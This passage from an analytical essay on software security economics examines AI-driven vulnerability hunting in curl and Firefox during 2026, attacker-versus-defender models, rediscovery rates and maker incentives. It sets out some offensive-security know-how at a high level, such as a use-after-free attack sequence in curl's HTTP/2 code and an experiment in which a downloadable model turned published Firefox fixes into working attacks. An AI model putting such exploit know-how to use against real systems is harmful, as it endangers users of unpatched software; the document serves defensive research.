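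A proof can exclude a whole class of flaws, as it did for read_name, so Livshits's further claim that nobody can prove the absence of flaws is too strong. It is a fair description of searching, though, and how much doubt a clean search leaves depends on how likely a flaw seemed beforehand. Suppose a scanner reports something in 80% of programs that contain a vulnerability and never raises a false alarm. A clean scan would lower a small program's chance of containing one from, say, 50% to 17%, but a large program's only from 99% to 95%.

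### Curl in 2026

Curl belongs in the second group. It is a large program with a long history of confirmed flaws, and many people search it with different tools. Stenberg also publishes the results in unusual detail, including the searches that found nothing.

By October 2025, curl's maintainers had worked through 809 possible problems that two AI analysers, ZeroPath and AISLE, had reported. They confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, wrote in a weekly email that he thought most of the easy fixes were done and saw "a diminishing return".

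On 6 May 2026 the curl project received a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first given only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, but Stenberg pointed out that there had been more bugs for them to find, and easier ones. He expected many more reports.

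They came within weeks. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues, one of which the maintainers treated as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Other researchers found more, and the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record for curl. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that four were medium severity and 14 were low. The oldest had been in the code since March 2001.

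On 24 August Stenberg posted that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own analyser on curl and delivered 29 reports within days. The maintainers gave six CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, and rated all six low severity. AISLE says one of the other 23 was a false alarm and the rest were valid minor bugs.

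In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, an article on AISLE's own website, Fort (2026) calls the result "six to zero". The comparison is stronger because Stenberg had published the other tools' empty results before AISLE started, but it doesn't show which tool is best. Curl's maintainers had already fixed what Mythos and Codex Security had found, so the empty results meant only that those two tools had stopped finding new flaws, however many they had found before.

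AISLE's scan was not complete either. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner reported the first curl flaw since 2023 that the maintainers rated high. It affects programs that upload data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers on one connection:

1. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer.
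2. Curl discards its record of the transfer but keeps a pointer to the memory where the record was.
3. While closing down, curl stores new data from the server in that same memory.
4. Curl follows the old pointer and reads the server's data as if it were the old record. The record includes the address of code to run next, so the server can now choose that address.

Programmers call this mistake a use-after-free. Ordinary use is very unlikely to produce such a sequence, but a hostile server can arrange most of it. Even then, the attack requires an upload of about 135 kilobytes and the right memory layout, and the attack code has to fit in about 23 bytes. Stenberg thinks most attempts would just crash the program.

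The flaw was serious enough for the maintainers to bring the next release forward by two weeks. They had 22 vulnerabilities to announce a week before the release and 24 by 14 October, as Stenberg reports in *curl 8.23.0*. AISLE had found 18 of the 24 in an audit after its August scan. Within two days of the release, the maintainers had confirmed five more.

The maintainers received a batch of 45 reports from OSS Scanner on 5 November and accepted five, all of low severity. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the fix suggested in one rejected report would have created the vulnerability that the report described. The maintainers had also raised their threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some reports they would once have accepted as vulnerabilities now count as ordinary bugs. A fall in confirmed vulnerabilities after this change would not by itself show that the code had improved.

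Stenberg judged that a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents programs from using memory they have already released, would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the maintainers had confirmed by November, including the one rated high severity. The other 67 would have remained. Many of AISLE's August findings, for example, involved wrong decisions about which certificates, cookies or connections to trust.

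The search was still producing findings in early December, although one week in November had brought eight reports and no confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, mentions 25 new OSS Scanner findings, all of low severity, that the maintainers had yet to assess, and 19 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting the next release.

### What the clean scans were worth

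The empty lists from August were poor evidence that curl had no vulnerabilities. Other searches found dozens more within two months. Some may have been in new code, but most probably weren't, since many curl flaws are old. Forecasts based on past finds were also unreliable. In late May the project estimated that it might publish 55 vulnerabilities by the end of the year, and in June the estimate rose above 70. By September it had published 45 and had at least 20 waiting, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*, wondered whether the total would stay below 80. It passed 80 in November. The number of finds depends on how many people search and how good their tools are, and both were changing quickly.

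But a count of 81 makes curl sound less secure than it is. Only one of the vulnerabilities published up to October was rated high severity, and it would be difficult to exploit. Stenberg complains that AI tools combine options in ways no real application would, then report the result as a vulnerability. Mythos correctly predicted in May that it would find nothing in curl's most heavily used and tested code. If years of testing had removed most of the common and dangerous flaws, better tools should find many obscure ones.

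Severity ratings are still less reassuring than they appear. The maintainers rate each flaw separately, but an attacker might combine several. The high-rated flaw also appeared among many minor ones, so the earlier results could not have shown that only minor ones remained. Stenberg observed in May that AI tools had found new examples of familiar mistakes, but no new kinds. If all the tools share that limitation, we would learn little about unfamiliar kinds of flaw even if the tools agreed completely, for the same reason that capture-recapture missed the 300.

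### The age of newly found flaws

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposes a different way to tell whether a program is running out of flaws. If tools can find nearly every flaw, they will soon clear out the old ones and then find only those that programmers have just introduced. The age of newly found flaws should therefore fall towards zero, and the number of bug fixes should fall as well.

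The idea predates the AI tools. Stenberg (2017), in *keep finding old security problems*, expected the age of vulnerabilities when reported to fall over time, but found little sign of this. Of the 64 vulnerabilities with usable dates, only 20 had been in public code for less than 1,000 days before someone reported them. The oldest had been there for almost 17 years.

In early May 2026, curl's recorded vulnerabilities had an average age of eight years and a median age of seven, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026*. By 26 June the median had fallen but was still above six years, and the average was above eight. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* concluded that the serious drop had not begun. He was sure the wave of reports would end, but could not say whether that would take six months or four years. June's fall in the median may mean little, because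 the median had also dipped to about six in an earlier count, in Stenberg's *more views on curl vulnerabilities*.

Curl's rate of bug fixes rose from 4.3 a day in its September release (302 fixes in 70 days) to 6.7 a day in its October release (281 fixes in 42 days). Part of the increase may come from more people looking for bugs and helping to fix them.

The published median changes slowly because it covers every vulnerability in curl's history. If the record contained 200 flaws and the next 24 were all brand new, the median would only move from about the 100th-youngest of the old flaws to the 88th. The median's fall in June means that more than half of that month's 18 flaws were younger than the previous median, even though one of them set the record for age. A median for each release or half-year would show a change much sooner.

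The age of newly found flaws would still need careful interpretation. It can fall because programmers have added a lot of faulty code, because searchers have started to look mainly at recent changes, or because current tools have found every old flaw they can recognise. In the last case, a single report from a better tool or a person with a new idea could push the age back up to 25 years.

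## Compare how fast attackers and defenders find flaws

A flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it, so a program with many flaws can stay safe as long as defenders find each one first. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that even a defender with vastly greater resources would usually fail to do this. He based the argument on a calculation about an imaginary attacker and defender.

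### Paddy and Brian

Anderson imagines an attacker, Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, and a defender, Brian, whose job is to stop him. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000. He supposes that this product has a million bugs, each turning up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

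At these rates, a tester finds some bug about every 1,000 hours:

```
Paddy:  1,000 hours / 1,000       = 1 bug a year
Brian:  10,000,000 hours / 1,000  = 10,000 bugs a year
chance that Brian has Paddy's bug = 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1%
```

The paper gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of finding any particular one, but he would need 100 million hours a year to reach those figures. The correct chance is 1% a year, which strengthens Anderson's argument. At that rate, Brian would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding a particular bug.

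Paddy, the attacker, can use any bug, but Brian, the defender, has to find the same one Paddy found. If Brian spends R hours searching for every hour Paddy spends, and the program has N bugs that are equally hard to find, the chance that Brian already has Paddy's first bug when Paddy finds it is R/(R + N). In this example R is 10,000, so Brian's chance is 1% if there are a million bugs, 50% if there are 10,000 and 99% if there are 100. The attacker's advantage therefore comes from the number of bugs, and a defender can overcome it if that number is small enough.

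Anderson considered three ways the defender's odds might improve. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, which leaves 10,000. Paddy would then need about a century to find one alone, but Anderson expected him to recruit 100 helpers or trade information with other groups. That would cut R to 100 and return Brian's chance to 1%. Second, a single fix might remove many bugs at once, such as a new compiler that prevents a common kind of memory overflow. Third, designers could make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that commercial makers would do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write and the makers need to attract developers.

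### Are flaws many, equal and independent?

The calculation depends on how many flaws there are, which experts have disagreed about. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered flaws. It quotes the security writer Dan Geer, who thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market, and Schneier, who called them plentiful but unevenly distributed.

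Anderson also assumes that every bug is equally hard to find, and dropping this assumption changes the result a great deal. Suppose the program has 500 easier flaws that each turn up once in a million hours, and 500,000 harder ones that each turn up once in a billion. Paddy still finds a flaw every 1,000 hours, but half the time it is an easier one. Brian finds practically all of the easier ones within a year, in his 10 million hours. He then has about a 50% chance of having already found Paddy's flaw, up from 1%, although neither of them searches any harder. Once Brian has fixed the easier flaws, Paddy needs about 2,000 hours to find the next one.

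Real searchers also don't work independently. They read the same publications, use the same tools and look where others have recently had success, so they are more likely to find the same flaws. An attacker with a method that defenders lack will find fewer of the flaws that defenders find. The rediscovery rate, which is the share of flaws that a second searcher also finds without learning of them from the first, reflects the net effect of all these factors.

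### Measured rediscovery rates

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, comes closest to measuring what Anderson asked about. Ablon and Bogart used the records of a private group that found vulnerabilities and built exploits for them between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of these roughly 200 zero-days other people later found and made public. They removed flaws from the count each year once they had become public, and found that outsiders disclosed a median of 5.76% of the remaining stockpile within a year. The figure was 0.87% for 90-day periods and about 40% for the whole 14 years.

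The 5.76% may understate the yearly risk that outsiders disclose a given flaw, because it is the median of yearly percentages that varied widely. The same study estimates that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before outsiders disclose the flaw. That estimate assumes a constant risk of disclosure, which works out to about 13.5% a year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)). It covers only 127 exploits with usable dates, so 13.5% isn't clearly the better figure, but together the two suggest a range of 5.76% to 13.5%.

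*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public and company records to count how many of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, were reported by at least two different parties.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
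| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures correct the first version of the study, from three months earlier, which counted some duplicates that Google's automated testing system generated or that one person submitted twice. Removing those duplicates lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

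The true rates could still be considerably higher. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so the count of rediscoveries for each flaw stops there, sometimes after only a week. Some records are also incomplete. Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta. Less severe flaws also seem to be rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe class and 28.1% for the next most severe.

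The two studies also compare different people. Everyone in the second study reported flaws to the maker, whereas the RAND study compared a private stockpile with what the public found. An attacker who keeps flaws secret, perhaps choosing ones that few others would notice, is more like the holders of that stockpile. In both studies, defenders did better than Brian's 1%, but a second party still missed most flaws. Before 2017, an attacker with a good zero-day could reasonably expect it to last more than a year.

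Ablon and Bogart point out two possible explanations for low rediscovery. Flaws may be so plentiful that searchers seldom find the same one, in which case fixing one hardly hinders an attacker. Or they may be so hard to find that few attackers ever find any. Both explanations can be partly true, but Ablon and Bogart also concluded that a serious attacker could always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, which fits the first explanation better.

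AI tools may have since raised these rates, because attackers and defenders can now run the same models on the same code. But nobody has repeated either measurement on a similar scale for 2026, and the curl project's experience suggests that different tools still find different flaws.

### Did OpenBSD run out of old flaws?

If a system has a finite number of flaws and defenders keep fixing them, the remaining ones should become harder to find. Rescorla looked for this effect in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. He therefore doubted that finding and fixing flaws made software much better.

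Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security their priority. They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and collected every vulnerability reported by November 2005. They then read old versions of the source code to find when each flaw first appeared. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 62% were already in version 2.3. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

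The decline was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws, and the true figure is longer because the count leaves out flaws that nobody had found yet. A statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 40. But Ozment and Schechter had tried seven such models, and only one fitted the data and predicted the next report acceptably.

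Ozment and Schechter also had no record of how many people were searching or how hard, and reports would have fallen in the same way if searchers had lost interest in old code. Because Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD for its unusual attention to security, its improvement is weak evidence about ordinary software. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both systems became less vulnerable with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

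A fall in vulnerability reports can partly reflect the limits of the tools people are using, as it did for Firefox. Six years after the Firefox data ends, its developers fixed more vulnerabilities in one month than in the whole previous year.

### When both sides search harder

Better tools help attackers as well as defenders, so it isn't obvious who gains when finding flaws becomes easier for everyone. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied this with contest success functions, which give each side's chance of winning based on how much both sides invest. In their model of software vulnerabilities, attackers benefit at first as both sides invest more, but defenders benefit once investment is high. They found the same pattern in a simple model of ground invasions.

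A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has a fixed number of flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with the same probability, p, independently of each other. The defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, and for each flaw the chance of that is p × (1 − p). The attacker's overall chance of success is then:

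| p | With 10 flaws | With 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

At first, more searching by both sides mostly helps the attacker, who finds flaws to exploit. Later, both sides find nearly every flaw, so few are left that only the attacker knows. If a system has more flaws, the defender has to search more thoroughly to make it equally safe. The extra searching is modest if all flaws are equally hard to find, since raising p, the chance of finding a given flaw, from 99% to 99.9% takes only 50% more searching.

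Even Brian could win under these conditions. For a 90% chance of finding all million bugs, he would need about 16 billion hours, or 1,600 years at his original rate. A tool that let him search 1,600 times as fast would cut that to a year. Real flaws vary in difficulty, however, and the hardest to find could take far longer. The calculation also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that both sides can find the same kinds of flaws, and that every user receives a fix before an attack. The events at Mozilla in 2026 are relevant to all three assumptions.

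### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla bases its claim that defenders can now find every flaw in Firefox on how quickly AI models have improved at finding them. A scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released in April. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's improvement, because Mozilla had meanwhile built its own automated system for running models, testing their findings and discarding the ones it couldn't reproduce.

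Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that April's releases fixed 423 security bugs in all, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos, other models, and other methods such as fuzzing. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. In one, a web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit field, a simple mistake that fuzzers had missed for years.

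Mozilla argues that attackers had an advantage when only human experts could find certain flaws. An attacker could pay for months of expert work on one target, while a defender couldn't afford the same scrutiny everywhere. Mozilla is now more optimistic because it says it has seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos can't, so defenders can search the whole program at that level. It has also seen no flaw that a top human researcher couldn't have found, so it expects future models to find more of the familiar kinds rather than new kinds beyond human understanding. This expectation holds only if people can still understand the code. If they can't, Mozilla concedes in a footnote, flaws could become more complicated at least as fast as the search tools improve.

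Any finite program has a finite number of defects, so saying this of Firefox establishes little. It matters more whether defenders find the defects before attackers do, and the evidence from April is mixed. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a page could trigger them. An attacker would usually have needed to combine several to get past Firefox's sandbox, but attackers could have been looking for the same flaws. Mozilla also said in its technical account, published two weeks later, that it had not yet found all the hidden flaws.

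Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, shared objects from which other objects in JavaScript inherit their properties. Mozilla then froze these prototypes by default instead of fixing each flaw separately. According to the logs of the AI searches, Mythos tried many times to escape by tampering with prototypes and failed. Anderson's second way out, one change that removes a whole group of flaws, evidently works against AI searchers as well.

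People and models kept finding flaws after April, including 81 found by OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) wrote in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases had contained more security fixes. They warned that CVE counts don't reliably measure security, because makers don't have to assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities they find themselves. Mozilla also now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw it finds itself, where it used to group many together.

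Nobody has yet shown that Firefox is running out of flaws. Seven months is a short time to judge, and each better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed. Running the same model with the same budget on successive releases would be a more useful test. If it found fewer flaws each time, the kinds of flaws it can recognise would be running out, regardless of the total number of reports.

### Fixes that users don't have yet

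A defender can find a flaw first and still lose during the patch gap, when a fix has been published but not yet delivered to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) measured this danger for Firefox. With colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, the three gave Mozilla's fixes still in that gap to GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. An attacker could have stolen files from anyone who merely visited a prepared web page with one of these versions.

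Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including the test environment and early trials, so a beginner couldn't have expected the same result for $1,000. But the preparation is paid for once and reused in later attacks. A similar amount spent on Chrome produced no successful attack, though Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from stronger models or better instructions.

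The experiment also found a flaw that Mozilla had not published, and Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October. So half a year after the search with Mythos, a freely available model found a useful flaw that was still in the browser. This one case doesn't refute a prediction about the future, but it makes it hard to argue that defenders had already found every flaw that attackers could find.

Both browsers now deliver updates every week, and Firefox sped up its release cycle in September. Weekly updates leave users exposed for several days if an attacker needs less than two. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. If a project develops its code in public, a large clean-up also gives attackers many more fixes to work from.

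### A stock of flaws with an inflow

The calculation with p assumed a fixed set of flaws, but programmers keep writing code, and new code adds flaws. The number of flaws falls only while defenders remove them faster than programmers add them.

OpenBSD version 2.3, for example, had 87 flaws that people found during the study. Over the next four release periods, about two years, developers removed 29 flaws but new versions added 36, so the stock rose to 94 by version 2.7. In the two periods after that, developers removed 38 flaws and new code added only four, so the stock fell quickly. This fall looks steeper than it was because the data include only flaws found by 2005, and people had less time to find the newest ones.

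Consider a program with 1,000 flaws. Each month, new code adds 50 and defenders find and remove 4% of the flaws present. In the first month they remove 40, so the stock grows to 1,010. It goes on growing until 4% of the stock equals 50, which happens at 1,250:

```
change each month = flaws added − (share removed × flaws present)
final level       = flaws added / share removed
                  = 50 / 0.04 = 1,250
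```

If better tools double the share removed to 8%, the stock falls towards 625. If defenders also catch 80% of new flaws before release, only ten reach users each month, and the stock falls towards 125. A single big clean-up has a much less lasting effect. If one search removes 600 of the original 1,000 flaws and the old rates then resume, the stock climbs from 400 back above 800 within a year and a half.

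Attackers search the same stock of flaws as defenders. Suppose attackers find 1% of the flaws present each month and defenders find 4%. Attackers then find about one flaw in five first, or, in the long run, about ten of the 50 that arrive each month. If only the defenders' rate doubles, that number falls to between five and six. If attackers get the same tool and their rate doubles too, the number returns to about ten, although defenders still find and fix each flaw sooner than before.

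This result looks less favourable to defenders than Garfinkel and Dafoe's, because here new flaws keep arriving before anyone has finished with the old ones. Catching flaws before release helps defenders no matter what tools attackers have. If defenders catch 80% of new flaws before release, attackers are first to find only two a month, whether both sides search at the original rates or twice as fast. Mozilla plans to catch more flaws before release by having models scan each change as programmers submit it. Attackers can also read public code before its release, but they cannot exploit a flaw until it is in someone's browser.

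Nobody outside Mozilla can supply these numbers for Firefox, and Mozilla may not be able to either. The number of flaws in Firefox almost certainly fell in April, unless programmers added more than the 423 they fixed. Whether it keeps falling depends on how many new flaws each release adds, which the count of fixes doesn't measure.

### HAWK, attacked before release

Cryptographers have long invited attacks on a design before anyone relies on it. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's report *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found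 the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

Halving a scheme's strength is a severe loss because cryptographers measure strength on a logarithmic scale. An attack that should have taken 2^128 steps would take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no users needed an update and attackers had no patch gap to exploit.

The flaw never entered the stock described above, because someone found it first. HAWK therefore supports the view that determined searchers break complex designs, but it also shows that they can do so before a design is in use. Two years of review missed the attack, which is a reason for caution about any design that has only survived inspection so far. An unused algorithm is also far easier to withdraw than a browser with 200 million users.

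## Work out who pays to find and fix flaws

The search that broke HAWK cost about $100,000 and protected everyone who might later have relied on it. Few products get such a search before release, because the maker would pay for it and other people would get most of the benefit. Each new flaw also tends to cost more to find than the last, so at some point it makes business sense to stop searching and ship, even if everyone in the company knows flaws remain.

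### When a maker stops searching

A maker that cares only about its own money follows a simple stopping rule:

```
keep searching while
    cost of finding and fixing the next flaw
    ≤ chance that attackers exploit it × the maker's loss if they do
```

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers have a 2% chance of exploiting each flaw the maker leaves in. A successful attack costs the maker $500,000 in emergency work and lost customers, so removing one flaw saves the maker $10,000 on average. Confirming a flaw, fixing it and shipping the fix takes $3,000 of staff time, which leaves up to $7,000 for finding it. The first flaw costs about $1,000 to find, and the cost doubles with every ten flaws found. The 28th flaw costs $6,964 to find and the 29th $7,464, so the maker stops at 28 and releases the program with 72 flaws.

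Now suppose that each attack also costs users $20 million. Removing a flaw then saves the maker and users a combined $410,000 on average, and searching is worthwhile up to the 86th flaw. Finding the 58 extra flaws would cost about $5.9 million and prevent about $23.8 million in expected losses. But the maker would save only $580,000 of that, so it has no financial reason to continue.

A maker that bore the whole loss would still release the program with 14 flaws. If attacks on different flaws are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one would fall from 77% to 25%.

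The example treats all flaws as equally attractive to attackers. In practice, a flaw that is expensive for the maker to find is often expensive for attackers too, so finding later flaws prevents less harm than finding earlier ones. Both stopping points would then come sooner, but the maker would still stop too early.

### Why the market doesn't correct this

Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders an externality. Anderson's 2001 paper, the source of the Paddy and Brian calculation, was mostly about incentives of this kind, and its best example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas British customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, which Anderson explained by their having a reason to spend the money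 well. The two countries' banks differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that changing who bears a loss can matter more than changing the security budget.

Buyers could reward careful makers by paying more for secure software, if they could recognise it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of bad used cars, or "lemons", to show why a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the programs on sale are secure, worth $100 to a buyer and costing $90 to supply, and the other half are insecure, worth $60 and costing $40. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $80, the average value. Careful makers lose $10 on each sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only insecure programs remain and pay no more than $60. A buyer and a careful maker would both gain from a sale at $95, but the buyer has no reason to believe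 the maker's claim that the program is secure.

Anderson applied this argument to security products. Anderson also pointed out that makers who pay for their own evaluation can choose the most lenient evaluator, which weakens independent certification as a remedy. Buyers can now also check a program with AI scanners, although a clean scan of a large program is weak evidence that it has no flaws.

Makers also gain from shipping first. Many programs become more valuable as more people use them, and switching is expensive for customers, so an early lead can decide who wins the market. Anderson thought it rational in such a market to ship on time and get security right by the third version. If finding each flaw in the example also delayed the release by a day, at a cost of $5,000 in sales, the maker would stop after ten flaws instead of 28.

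Some makers pay outsiders to search for flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Google paid more than $17 million in such rewards in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. One broker's 2024 price list offered up to $3 million for a single attack on Chrome. The broker was buying a reliable, secret attack, which may combine several flaws, whereas a reward usually pays for evidence of one flaw.

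### What cheap AI search changes

If AI makes searching ten times cheaper, the same stopping rule gives quite different results:

| Loss that counts | Cost of searching | Flaws found | Flaws left | Chance that attackers exploit at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's only | Original | 28 | 72 | 77% |
| Everyone's | Original | 86 | 14 | 25% |
| Maker's only | One tenth | 61 | 39 | 55% |
| Everyone's | One tenth | 100 | 0 | 0% |

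The maker removes all 100 flaws only when search is cheap and it bears full responsibility. This assumes that the tools can recognise every flaw, and real tools miss some. When search gets cheaper, a maker that counts only its own loss finds more searching worthwhile, so its total spending on search barely changes, from $89,000 to $101,000. Its spending on confirming, fixing and shipping more than doubles, from $84,000 to $183,000.

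Pesoli and colleagues expect the same shift in practice. The 22 Firefox vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found came from 112 reports that Anthropic submitted to Mozilla. If an expert takes half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking alone costs $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that computing costs $227 to $909 per vulnerability, assuming the whole search cost between $5,000 and $20,000. All these costs are estimates, but they show that most of the expense could remain even if searching were free.

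Mozilla's experience fits this. OpenAI and Anthropic let it use their models for free, yet Firefox's developers now spend 27% of their engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. This information comes from *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article that relies on foreign media reports. If total effort stayed the same, the effort left for other work fell by about a fifth, from about 90% of the total to 73%.

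### The backlog in open-source software

The largest public record of this bottleneck is Anthropic's (2026) ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic says human review is the rate-limiting step, and it has confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

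Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 11,813 candidate flaws between 8 September and 2 November and marked only 15 more flaws as fixed.

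These counts make the repairs look slower than they are. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic knows of 629 flaws with a published fix, and that the 217 are only those with the status "fixed". Well over half of the ledger's entries also date from after 8 September, so many maintainers had probably had only weeks to respond. An earlier version of Anthropic's count, quoted in May in a post on the security mailing-list site Openwall (2026), gives a better comparison. Maintainers had then fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November they had fixed 629 of 5,087, or 12%. The number of unfixed flaws still nearly tripled over that time, from 1,499 to 4,458.

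A large backlog doesn't necessarily mean many attacks. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found and knew of attacks on only two. But attackers with a similar model could also find the flaws still in the backlog.

Companies with paid staff can do more of this work. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Chrome's developers use AI to sort reports and write fixes as well as to find flaws, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). If this works well elsewhere, the $3,000 in the example will fall too. Someone would still have to check whether a fix is correct and whether it breaks anything users depend on.

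Checking reports before sending them also moves work away from maintainers. Cornelißen runs a small AI search that verifies each flaw before reporting it and supplies evidence. Maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. Whoever runs the search pays for the checking, which limits how many reports they can send.

### Curl's month without reports

Around the end of May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. As *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes, someone has to check each claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code and write a public explanation. Stenberg was already working more than 50 hours a week, and his wife had begun to worry. Some companies pay for curl support, so a few people can work on it full time, but most of the companies that rely on it pay nothing. He wrote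 that he was jealous of projects that had released a disastrous bug, because some of them then got the money to hire engineers.

In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl's maintainers would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. He didn't know whether attackers had gained from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

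Paying customers kept their support throughout July, so any worried company could have bought a contract, but no new customers came. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried either. They may also have been waiting for someone else to pay, since a company that funds curl's security bears the full cost and shares the benefit with every other user.

According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues since 26 October. This spares the maintainers the work of handling these reports in private, but it lets attackers read about the flaws before a fix exists.

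### How European law shifts the cost

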